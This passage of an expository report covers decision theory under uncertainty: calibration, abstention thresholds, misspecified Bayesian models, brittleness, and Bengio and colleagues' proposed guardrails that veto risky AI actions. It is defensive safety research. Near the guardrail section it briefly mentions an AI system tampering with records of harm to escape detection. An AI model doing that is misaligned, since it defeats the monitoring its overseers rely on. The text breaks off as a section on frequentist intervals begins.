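# Bayesian, frequentist and engineering approaches to uncertainty in decisions, and the problem of knowing when you are guessing

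## What a probability tells a decision-maker, and what it leaves out

Decision-making under uncertainty means choosing an action when its result depends on something the decision-maker does not know. A doctor reading a scan does this, as does a program that brakes a car or answers a question. Most formal methods start by giving each possible outcome a probability, a number between 0 and 1. Statisticians, philosophers and engineers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what that number means, and about what to do when nobody has good grounds for choosing one. The disagreement matters in practice for machines that act on their own predictions, because a machine can output 0.9 after a million relevant cases or after almost none.

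### Two coins

Suppose that someone has tossed one coin thousands of times and found it fair, but nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may favour either side by any amount. Both coins get a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss, the first because the record supports that figure and the second only because nothing favours heads over tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a pair like this to separate the balance of evidence (which way it leans) from its weight (how much of it there is). The economist John Maynard Keynes described the intuition behind weight in 1921, writing that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but either way supplies "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

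The difference between the coins shows after a few more tosses. Let θ be the share of heads a coin would give in the long run. The Beta(a, b) distribution is a standard way to represent belief about θ, and it gives heads a probability of a/(a + b) on the next toss. Beta(1, 1) suits the untested coin because it treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Beta(1000, 1000) suits the tested coin because it puts nearly all its weight within three percentage points of one half. Updating adds 1 to a for each head and 1 to b for each tail. Now suppose that each coin lands heads in 8 of 10 new tosses.

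$$\text{tested: } \frac{1000+8}{2000+10} \approx 0.50 \qquad\qquad \text{untested: } \frac{1+8}{2+10} = 0.75$$

The belief before the tosses is the prior, and the belief after them is the posterior. The values 0.50 and 0.75 are predictive probabilities, which are probabilities of the next outcome averaged over everything the predictor is unsure of (here θ).

Philosophers who defend single probabilities point to exactly this behaviour. Belief about the tested coin is resilient, they reply, and belief about the untested coin is not, so ordinary probability theory does represent the weight of evidence. It represents it in how the number would move. That seems right as far as it goes. But whoever receives only the 0.5, and has to act on it, does not receive the two Beta distributions along with it. (Others would describe the untested coin with a credal set, a whole set of probability distributions,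 in place of one.)

In this report, a prediction is a guess when the predictor's data and model do not support it well enough for the decision at hand, whatever probability comes with it. Whether a prediction is a guess therefore depends on the stakes. A probability of 0.5 for the untested coin is good enough for deciding who washes the dishes, but it is a guess for someone about to bet a house. The problem of knowing when you are guessing is whether a predictor can recognize its own guesses early enough to ask, wait or stop. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the machine-learning version of this goal as building systems that "know what they don't know".

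### Belief, frequency and bounds

Bayesians take probability to be a degree of belief. They assign a probability to anything they are unsure of, including the bias of a coin that nobody has tossed, and revise it by the rule of conditional probability as data come in. The calculation above is Bayesian throughout. This approach has the advantage of always giving a probability of heads on the next toss that takes account of the evidence so far. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the prior before there are any data to justify it.

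Frequentists reserve the word "probability" for the share of times something happens in a long run of repetitions. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued for this view in *The Probability of Induction* (1878). On this view, the untested coin has a fixed θ that nobody knows, and it makes no sense to call one value of θ more probable than another. A frequentist can instead choose a procedure with a known limit on its errors, such as a rule that classifies a fair coin as biased in at most 5% of uses. A fair coin gives a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven in about 11% of ten-toss runs, so the result above is not enough to classify the coin as biased under such a rule. The 5% describes how the rule performs over many uses, not the particular coin being tested.

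Engineers often work from bounds, setting limits on the conditions a system can face and choosing a design whose worst result within those limits is bearable. If tests show only that θ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, an even-money bet of 1 on heads loses at most 0.1 per toss on average. With the untested coin, the limits are 0 and 1, and the bet could lose the whole stake every time. A designer who works from bounds refuses that bet, and so gives up the winnings if the coin favours heads. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, likewise describes "safe" actions as those that guarantee a result in every state compatible with what the agent has observed, but sacrifice peak performance.

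### Why a single bet does not separate the coins

The standard recipe for turning probabilities into choices is expected utility. Give each combination of action a and state of the world s a utility u(s, a), a number for how good the result is. Weight each utility by the probability of the state, add up, and take the action with the highest total:

$$U(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(s,a)$$

An even-money bet on heads pays 1 or loses 1, so it is worth 2θ − 1 if θ is known. If θ is unknown, the bet is worth the average of 2θ − 1 over one's beliefs about θ, which depends only on the mean of θ. That mean is 0.5 for both coins, so both bets are worth 0. More generally, Simeone shows that an agent who cares only about average utility, and whose assumed model is right, can act on the predictive probabilities alone and ignore the rest of its uncertainty.

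The difference between the tested and untested coins doesn't affect the bet when the bettor gets only one bet and can't watch a toss first. If the bettor can watch one free toss before choosing a side, the untested coin has a 2/3 probability of repeating the side it just showed, so the bet is worth 1/3. For the tested coin, the free toss is worth practically nothing. An agent that can ask a question before acting therefore needs to know which coin it has, even though the two bets are identical without the free toss.

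In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight built a theory of business on this distinction. He used "risk" for cases where someone can measure the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can, usually because the situation is too unlike others to be grouped with them. A champagne maker whose bottles burst at a steady rate faces a risk, which becomes a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory faces uncertainty, because there are too few similar decisions to tabulate.

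Knight wrote that measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty make no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue. He imagined an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three reds to each black, and another knows only that both colours are present. If the second man has to bet, he must bet as if the chances were equal. Knight added that hardly any decision is so isolated.

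The coins show how much grouping matters. Over 1,000 tosses, the tested coin has a better than 99% probability of giving between 450 and 550 heads, so a person who takes the even-money bet 1,000 times can plan on roughly breaking even. For the untested coin, every count of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely under the flat prior, so the probability of landing in the same range is about 10%. Repetition averages out the luck of individual tosses but doesn't correct a mistaken belief about θ, because the same mistake affects all 1,000 bets.

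Current writing on machine learning has its own pair of terms for the two ingredients. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that one attributes to chance in the process itself, such as the next toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that one attributes to the predictor's lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair. For the coins the split is exact. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the next toss is then the average of θ(1 − θ), which is the chance part, plus the variance of θ, which is the ignorance part:

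| Belief about θ | Chance part | Ignorance part | Total | Share due to ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1000, 1000) | 0.2499 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.05% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Beta(9, 3), the untested coin after 8 heads in 10 | 0.1731 | 0.0144 | 0.1875 | 8% |

The first two rows have the same total, so the predictive probability alone is not enough to tell them apart. Researchers dispute whether the split holds in models more complicated than a coin. Epistemic uncertainty is also not quite Knight's uncertainty, because the 33% is calculated using the flat prior, and Knight had in mind cases where nobody could defend such a prior.

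### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

If a judgment is too unusual to group with similar situations, it can still be grouped with other judgments by the same person. Knight observed that people do this all the time when they decide whose opinion to trust. Statisticians do it formally by measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Rudner and Toner give the example of a program that looks for disease in images of the retina. If the program is calibrated, 80% of the images it scores at 80% show a diseased eye. A doctor can use these scores even when they are too low for a diagnosis. Patients scored at 30% and 0.1% both probably have healthy eyes, but only the patient at 30% obviously needs another test.

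A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without telling a decision-maker anything about individual cases. Suppose one retina in five is diseased, and a forecaster reports that overall frequency, the base rate, for every patient without looking at the scan. She is perfectly calibrated because 20% of the patients to whom she assigns a 20% probability turn out to have the disease. Simeone proves that acting on calibrated probabilities as if they were true is the best available policy, on average, for anyone who sees only those probabilities. This applies to the base-rate forecaster too, but because she gives every patient the same probability, the best policy for a doctor who sees only her forecasts is to treat every patient alike.

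She lacks discrimination, which for a system that reports confidence in its own answers means how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. An invented example shows how the two properties differ. A system answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and can use one of three methods to assign a confidence to each answer. The "flat" method reports 80% every time. The "sorted" method reports 98% on fifty answers, of which 49 are right, and 62% on the other fifty, of which 31 are right. The "inflated" method uses the same two halves but reports 99% and 95%.

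A common overall measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average, over all predictions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster does best by reporting what she believes, because if she believes the event has probability q, her expected score for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q.

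| Method | Reported confidence | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% on everything | Yes | No | 0.160 |
| Sorted | 98% or 62% | Yes | Yes | 0.128 |
| Inflated | 99% or 95% | No | Yes | 0.182 |

The inflated method scores worse than the flat one, although it sorts the answers exactly as well as the best of the three. Its Brier score is 0.1600 − 0.0324 + 0.0545, which is the base-rate score, minus a credit for sorting, plus a penalty for miscalibration. A poor Brier score can therefore come from weak sorting or from miscalibration, and the remedy depends on which it is.

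### When to abstain

Abstention means declining to predict or act, or passing the decision to someone else. Expected utility gives an exact rule for it. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer cost k, and abstaining earn 0. If the answer is right with probability p, then answering is worth p − (1 − p)k on average. That beats 0 when

$$p - (1-p)k > 0 \;\Longleftrightarrow\; p(1+k) > k \;\Longleftrightarrow\; p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

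If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, k = 1 and the threshold is 50%. With k = 9 it is 90%, and with k = 99 it is 99%.

Engineers know this as Chow's rule, after C.-K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites his papers of 1957 and 1970. The literature usually assigns a penalty of 1 to an error, 0 to a right answer and c to abstaining, so the machine should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + k) makes the two versions equivalent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold the probability is on. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the machine should answer whether its probability of being right is 0.88 or 0.96.

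Abstaining usually has a downside. A stopped car blocks the road, and a question sent to an expert takes up the expert's time. If abstaining carries a penalty of d, the threshold falls to (k − d)/(1 + k), so with k = 9 and d = 1 the system should answer when its probability of being right is at least 80%. Simeone mentions another method, which scores the system on the result of whoever makes the final decision. If that is a person who is right with probability q, faces the same payoffs and whose time carries no penalty, the threshold is q, whatever the value of k.

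Under the original rule with k = 9, the flat method never reaches 90%, so the system abstains on everything and earns 0. The sorted method lets through the fifty answers at 98%, which gain 49 points and lose 9, for a total of 40. The inflated method lets through all 100 answers, which gain 80 points and lose 180, for a total of −100. No threshold earns more than 0 with the flat method. The inflated method is easier to fix because its scores are in the right order, and raising the threshold from 90% to 97% recovers the full 40 points. But finding out that the threshold needs raising takes a record of past answers checked against the truth.

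The rule is therefore only as good as p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which it calls impossible in practice. Suppose an untested coin lands heads nine times in a row, and a system must predict the next toss or abstain, with k = 9. With a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the probability of heads is 10/11, or 91%, so the system should answer. With a Beta(50, 50) prior, which is reasonable for someone who thinks most coins are close to fair, the probability is 59/109, or 54%, so the system should abstain. Both calculations are correct. Whether the 91% is knowledge or a guess depends on whether the flat prior suited this coin, which the threshold test does not check.

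In modern machine learning, p itself may be unreliable. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the probabilities Chow's rule needs are hard to estimate with deep neural networks. Rudner and Toner give two reasons to distrust the scores these networks output. First, training rewards accurate answers more than calibrated ones, so a score of 99.9% need not be any more reliable than one of 95%. Second, the scores must add up to one across the available answers, even if none of them is right. Their example is a system that reads handwritten zip codes and is given an envelope with a squashed bug on it. The system can output only the ten digits, and if one of them scores above 90%, Chow's rule with k = 9 accepts that answer.

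## What Bayesian theory guarantees, and what happens when the model is wrong

After nine heads in a row, one reasonable prior gave the next head a 91% probability and another gave it 54%, and the abstention rule gave no way to choose between them. Bayesian theory has strong theorems about how to keep probabilities consistent, revise them and act on them. In most of these theorems, an agent is judged by its own beliefs, so their practical value depends on how good those beliefs were to begin with.

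### Sure losses and consistent preferences

In *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets she would accept. Suppose she names a price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and another price for a ticket that pays 1 if it lands tails. If her prices are 0.6 for heads and 0.5 for tails, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for 1.1. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses 0.1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a person is safe from Dutch books only if her prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. Obeying them is also enough, because every package of bets then has an average gain of zero by her own probabilities, which would be impossible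 if she lost in every case.

The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief. For the untested coin, the flat prior gives heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2 and two heads in a row 1/3, so the rule of conditional probability requires 2/3 for a second head after a first. If the bettor plans to price the second head at 1/2 instead, the bookmaker can sell her a ticket on two heads for 1/3 and pay her 1/4 for her promise to pay him 1/2 if the first toss is heads. If the first toss is tails, she has paid 1/3 and received 1/4. If it is heads, she also pays him the 1/2, then sells him the two-heads ticket for 1/2, her new price. Either way she ends up 1/12 poorer.

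Leonard Savage, an American statistician, did without betting prices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and started from preferences among actions. He assumed, among other things, that a person can rank any two actions, and that her ranking ignores the states in which both have the same result. If two routes to work are equally slow when it snows, the chance of snow should not affect which one she prefers. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies his full list of axioms chooses as if she had one probability distribution over states and one utility for each result, and maximized expected utility. (Abraham Wald's complete class theorem arrives at nearly the same rules from frequentist premises.)

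None of this determines which probabilities someone should have. Someone who is sure that every coin has two heads can be coherent and still lose her bet whenever a coin lands tails. The premises are also open to dispute. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) mentions a debate over Cox's theorem, which is another argument for Bayesian reasoning. The debate is about whether it is natural to assume that a single number can always represent what someone knows about an event. Dutch book arguments need a similar assumption, because they require the bettor to buy and sell a bet at the same price. Savage meant his theory for "small worlds", in which the agent has already listed the states and actions that matter. He conceded that nobody could plan even a picnic by working through every possibility in advance.

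### From data to an action

Write θ for a hypothesis, D for the data d₁, …, dₙ, s for the state that matters to the decision and a for an action. If the data points are independent once θ is fixed, the Bayesian recipe has three steps:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(d_i\mid\theta)$$

$$p(s\mid D)=\sum_\theta p(s\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)$$

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_s p(s\mid D)\,u(s,a)$$

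The first line gives the posterior, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The second gives the predictive probability, p(s | D), and the third gives the action with the highest expected utility. As with the single bet on a coin, an agent that cares only about average utility (a risk-neutral agent) needs nothing from the data beyond p(s | D), because the data affect an action's average utility only through that probability.

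A tempting short cut is to replace the posterior with the single best-fitting θ. Simeone warns that this throws away the uncertainty about θ and tends to make results fall short of what the agent expected. Consider a delivery robot that has to cross a path. Proceeding earns 1 if the path is clear and costs 100 if a person is there, and stopping earns 0. If a person is there with probability p, proceeding is worth

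$$(1-p)-100p = 1-101p$$

so the robot should proceed only when p is below 1/101, just under 1%. After one clear crossing, the best-fitting rate of people on the path is zero, and the short cut values the next crossing at 1. With a flat prior over the rate, the probability of a person is still 1/3, and proceeding is worth about −33. The robot needs 100 clear crossings before proceeding beats stopping.

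Few real models allow such an easy calculation. Most systems that use Bayesian methods approximate the posterior, for example with Bayesian neural networks or ensembles of networks.

### What it is worth to look first

Now suppose the robot's predictive probability of a person is 0.005, so that proceeding is worth 0.495. It could have reached this figure in different ways. Every model it considers might give a 0.005 chance that somebody steps out. Or one model, with a weight of 0.005, might give probability 1 to a person standing behind the hedge, while all the others give probability 0. The robot should proceed in both cases if it has to choose at once.

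The value of information is the expected gain from observing something before deciding. If the robot could learn which model is right, the gain would be

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid D)\,\max_a U(a\mid\theta)\;-\;\max_a\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid D)\,U(a\mid\theta)$$

where U(a | θ) is the expected utility of action a if θ is true. When every model gives 0.005, the robot would proceed whatever it learned, so learning is worth nothing. When one model is certain of a person, the robot would stop in that case and proceed in the others, for an average of 0.995. Learning which model is right is then worth 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5, slightly more than the crossing itself.

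| Probability of a person under each model | When the robot would stop | Value of learning which model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 under every model | Never | 0 |
| 0.002 or 0.008, equally likely | Never | 0 |
| 0 or 0.01, equally likely | If 0.01 is right | 0.005 |
| 0.1 with weight 0.05, otherwise 0 | If 0.1 is right | 0.455 |
| 1 with weight 0.005, otherwise 0 | If 1 is right | 0.5 |

The predictive probability is 0.005 in every row. Disagreement between models matters to a decision only when it could change the action. In the second row the models disagree by a factor of four, but both give probabilities on the same side of the 1/101 threshold, so the robot has no reason to seek an answer.

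A perfect view of the path would be worth 0.5 in every row, provided the person is already there to be seen. The rows differ in how much the robot can gain by learning about the models, for instance by asking someone who knows the site. In the last row, a sensor that detects 90% of people and raises a false alarm on 2% of clear paths is still worth 0.43.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent like this, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The robot could use the expected gain from information to decide when to ask, but it calculates that gain from its own posterior. If no model in its list includes anyone behind the hedge, the calculated gain is zero and the robot doesn't ask.

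### When every hypothesis is false

If the true hypothesis is among those considered, Bayesian updating usually finds it. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. If someone draws a coin at random and tosses ten heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives a 91% probability that she holds the odd coin. Slight mistakes about the number of coins or their fairness barely change this figure, and more tosses make up for large mistakes. For example, someone who thinks the bag holds a million coins needs 30 heads in a row to be 99.9% sure that the coin is the odd one. More generally, when a model has finitely many parameters, includes the truth and gives some prior weight to the neighbourhood of every parameter value, the posterior converges on the truth under fairly mild conditions.

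Misspecification is the case in which none of the hypotheses is true. Suppose an agent believes that a coin's long-run share of heads is either 0.4 or 0.7, with equal probability. The coin is in fact fair, and 1,000 tosses give 500 heads. The odds between the two hypotheses become

$$\frac{p(0.4\mid D)}{p(0.7\mid D)}=\frac{0.4^{500}\times 0.6^{500}}{0.7^{500}\times 0.3^{500}}=\left(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\right)^{500}\approx 10^{29}$$

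The agent is now practically certain that the probability of heads is 0.4. It will pay up to 0.60 for a ticket on tails that is really worth 0.50, and further tosses will only make it surer. By the variance split used for the two coins, the share of its uncertainty due to ignorance has dropped from 9% to almost exactly zero. The value of learning which hypothesis is right has also dropped to almost zero, so by every measure available inside the model, the agent has finished learning.

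The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data, on average, than the truth does. Owhadi and colleagues note that a misspecified posterior normally settles on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. For a fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the hypothesis 0.4 and 0.087 for 0.7. The agent therefore correctly picks the better of its two hypotheses, but the posterior odds don't show whether that hypothesis is any good.

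Sometimes the posterior never settles. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two hypotheses on opposite sides of the truth and equally far from it, such as a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of heads for a fair coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which gives odds of several hundred thousand to one. The favoured hypothesis keeps switching for ever. Two robots with the same prior but different tosses could each be almost certain of opposite hypotheses.

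A model can also match the truth on ordinary cases and fail on rare ones. If an agent assumes that measurements follow a normal distribution, its posterior settles on the right mean and standard deviation even when the assumption is false. The probability of a result six or more standard deviations from the mean is then about 2 in a billion under the normal model. Under some other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, it is 1 in 36, about 14 million times higher. Owhadi and colleagues admit that this comparison is almost perversely extreme, since a moderate amount of data would reveal such a distribution. A distribution that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails, where the disasters lie, is harder to detect.

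Working Bayesians have long known about this problem, and they usually deal with it by checking the model itself against the data. A coin with a rate of 0.4 gives 500 or more heads in 1,000 tosses about once in ten billion runs, so comparing the data with the winning hypothesis will show that something is wrong. In 1980 the statistician George Box recommended using Bayesian methods to estimate within a model and significance tests to criticize it.

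It also helps to give a small prior probability to a broader hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives a prior probability of one in a million to a reserve hypothesis, under which the rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and splits the rest between rates of 0.4 and 0.7. After the same 1,000 tosses, the reserve hypothesis has about 98% of the posterior probability, and the agent predicts heads with probability very close to 0.5.

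These remedies work well for mistakes that somebody has anticipated. But suppose the 1,000 tosses had strictly alternated between heads and tails. The reserve hypothesis still treats the tosses as independent, so the agent gives the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads, even though the pattern makes the result easy to predict. Counting runs would reveal the problem, but counting heads would not. Whoever checks the model has to think of the right check, and for events too rare to appear in the data, there may be nothing to check against.

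### Expecting to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the British statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain, before she starts, that she will turn out to be calibrated. This result is odd because a forecaster might hope to learn from her track record whether to trust her probabilities.

Suppose a Bayesian forecaster gives a probability of rain every morning and learns every evening whether it rained. Her error each day is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus her forecast, so rain after a 70% forecast gives an error of 0.3. By her own probabilities, the expected error is zero given everything she knew that morning. A version of the law of large numbers then implies that, by those same probabilities, the running average of her errors tends to zero with probability 1. The same holds for only the days with forecasts near 70%, or only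 the days after a storm, as long as there are infinitely many such days and the rule for choosing them uses only information available beforehand.

The "probability 1" in Dawid's theorem is the forecaster's own probability. The agent with the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7 satisfies the theorem. It is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 0.4 or 0.7 and that its forecasts will converge to that share. But half the tosses land heads, a result to which it gave probability zero, and it goes on forecasting 0.4 for ever. Dawid regarded his theorem as a problem for coherence as a standard of rationality. Coherence requires a forecaster to be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run, even though it is sensible to consider whether her probabilities need adjusting.

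David Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no prior makes a forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies on every possible sequence. For any fixed rule that turns past weather into a forecast, there is a possible sequence in which it rains on exactly the days when the forecast is 50% or lower, so the forecast probabilities don't match how often it rains.

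This problem is less serious for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather, than for traffic predictions, which drivers can see and respond to. *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, shows that a forecaster who partly randomizes her forecasts can get as close to calibration as she likes on any sequence, as long as each day's outcome can't depend on that day's random draw. She needs no knowledge of the weather to do this, so she could be calibrated and still of little use, like the forecaster who reports the base rate to every patient.

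The philosopher Gordon Belot made a related charge in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride. Bayesians must be certain that they will converge to the truth as data accumulate, as well as that they are calibrated. Someone watching a coin might ask whether it will eventually land only heads. Suppose she is open-minded, meaning that a long enough run of heads can always raise her probability for "yes" above 50%, and further tails can always bring it back below. Some sequences will then move her probability back and forth across 50% for ever, so she never settles on an answer. She gives those sequences a total probability of zero, although they are typical in the topological sense that Belot used.

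Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that this notion of "typical" is a poor guide to belief. By the same standard, a typical sequence of coin tosses has no long-run share of heads, and anyone who adopted the standard would have to hold extreme beliefs. Adam Elga pointed out in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Bayesians can doubt their own convergence if they give up countable additivity, a technical axiom about infinite collections of events. These replies seem to weaken Belot's objection, but they do less against Dawid's point, which doesn't depend on topology. Coherence alone makes an agent sure that it is calibrated, so its confidence is not evidence of calibration.

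### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues found that a wrong model still leads to nearly right conclusions if it is very close to the truth and there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with the bag of coins. But for measurements on a continuous scale, or on a fine enough grid, a model very close to the truth can lead to completely wrong conclusions. Two people can start from models as similar as one likes, see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Any prior and model can be changed slightly to produce whatever conclusion one wants.

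For example, suppose a sensor takes 1,000 distance readings, recorded so finely that no single reading has a probability above one in a million under any hypothesis. Someone who favours one hypothesis could alter all the others by giving zero probability to the exact values the sensor recorded and spreading the lost probability over the remaining values. This changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001 under any hypothesis. But it makes the readings impossible under every hypothesis except the favoured one, which then has all the posterior probability.

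Nobody would build this model, because it could be written down only after seeing the readings and it has holes that no physical theory would predict. The theorem is about the worst model in the neighbourhood and doesn't establish how often a reasonable person would choose it. Still, data can usually show only that a model is close to the truth in some such overall sense, and that kind of closeness doesn't protect the posterior. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that brittleness does not appear to come mainly from the Bayesian method and holds more generally.

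Owhadi and colleagues suggest that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness, because a method that responds to fine details of the data is also sensitive to small errors in how the model treats those details. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson address this trade-off in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (2019) by asking how probable it is that a hypothesis would generate data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data. In practice, this roughly means raising the likelihood to the power m/(m + n), so that n observations never count for more than m. With m = 20, the odds between 0.4 and 0.7 after 1,000 tosses are about 3.7 to 1 instead of 10²⁹ to 1, and they never rise above 3.8 to 1. The agent remains unsure, as it should, but it would also remain unsure if 0.4 were exactly right. The method also requires someone to choose m.

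### Bounding the probability of harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others use several of these ideas in their proposal for a guardrail, a program that vetoes an AI system's action when the risk of harm is too high. Suppose there are several theories, all compatible with the data and one of them correct, and each gives an estimate of the probability of harm. If the guardrail averages the estimates, the wrong theories can outweigh the correct one. If it uses the highest estimate, it never underestimates the risk, but it may veto every action. The proposed guardrail uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

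The simplest version assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed process. Let h(τ) be the probability of harm under theory τ, let τ* be the true theory, and let τ̃ be the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. With enough data the true theory has the largest posterior weight, and then

$$p(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\; p(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\; p(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

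Dividing by p(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the cautious theory does not underestimate the true risk. The proof shows that this holds from some point on, but does not identify that point.

A second version drops the assumption of independent draws and holds from the start. It rests on a fact about Bayesian updating: with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. A true theory that starts at 0.01 has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.0005 for ever. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

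$$h(\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\ \text{kept}} h(\tau)$$

For the delivery robot, this bound distinguishes two cases that have the same predictive probability. Suppose α = 0.0002 and the guardrail vetoes any crossing with a bound above 1%. If every theory gives 0.005, the bound is 0.005 and the robot goes. If a theory with weight 0.005 makes it certain that a person is there, the guardrail keeps that theory, the bound is 1 and the robot stops. By stopping, the robot gives up a crossing that was worth 0.495 on average by its own posterior.

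The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list and has some prior weight. Suppose heads is the harm, and consider again the agent that allows only 0.4 and 0.7 as the probability of heads. After its 1,000 tosses, 0.7 has far too little weight for the guardrail to keep it. The guardrail keeps only 0.4 and bounds the risk at 0.4 when the true risk is 0.5, and the calculation gives no warning of the error. Even when the true theory is on the list, the right α depends on that theory's prior weight, and nobody knows which theory it is.

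Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions. The reward of each action depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and a reward above a set limit counted as an explosion and ended the game. The agent initially considered all 1,024 possible lists equally likely. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with α near 0 rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α near 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were common. Intermediate values did slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the ordinary predictive probability. The theorem gives a meaningful guarantee in this game only if α is below 1/1,024, and at such values the guardrail rejects almost every action. The game did not test misspecification, because the true list was always among the candidates.

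Accurate data also cannot distinguish a theory of when harm happens from a theory of when someone records harm, because the two make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories under consideration. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can at least avoid the first act of tampering.

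Nobody can compute the exact posterior over theories for realistic systems, so a trained network would have to estimate it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio regards this as partly good news, because such estimates can approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, without more data. But if the model is misspecified, more computing power would bring the estimates closer to a misspecified posterior.

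Later work builds on that distinction. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor to match the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, with no reward for what its answers bring about. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far. Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise those odds beyond a set limit even behind the guardrail:

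$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\; C\times R$$

If the randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how well they match the posterior, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. If such a C exists, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a harm needed 10,000 errors, each with an independent 1% chance, its probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Nobody can compute C or R directly, and a search for dangerous predictors could show that R is large but not prove that it is small.

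The same paper defines epistemic caution, a property close to knowing when one is guessing. At the 0.1 level, a predictor fails if it gives a claim more than 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%, and likewise at the low end. The paper assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it meets in use, which makes such failures vanishingly rare. But a predictor that copies a confident mistake in the posterior passes this test. Bengio and colleagues say that their safety result is relative to the posterior rather than the truth, and that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop such systems, also presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

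## What frequentist theory guarantees, and what its averages hide

Bayesian guarantees depend on somebody's prior and model. Frequentists look for guarantees that hold whatever the truth is, and they get them by making claims about procedures. However, a decision-maker may learn little from these claims about the case she is facing.

### Neyman's intervals

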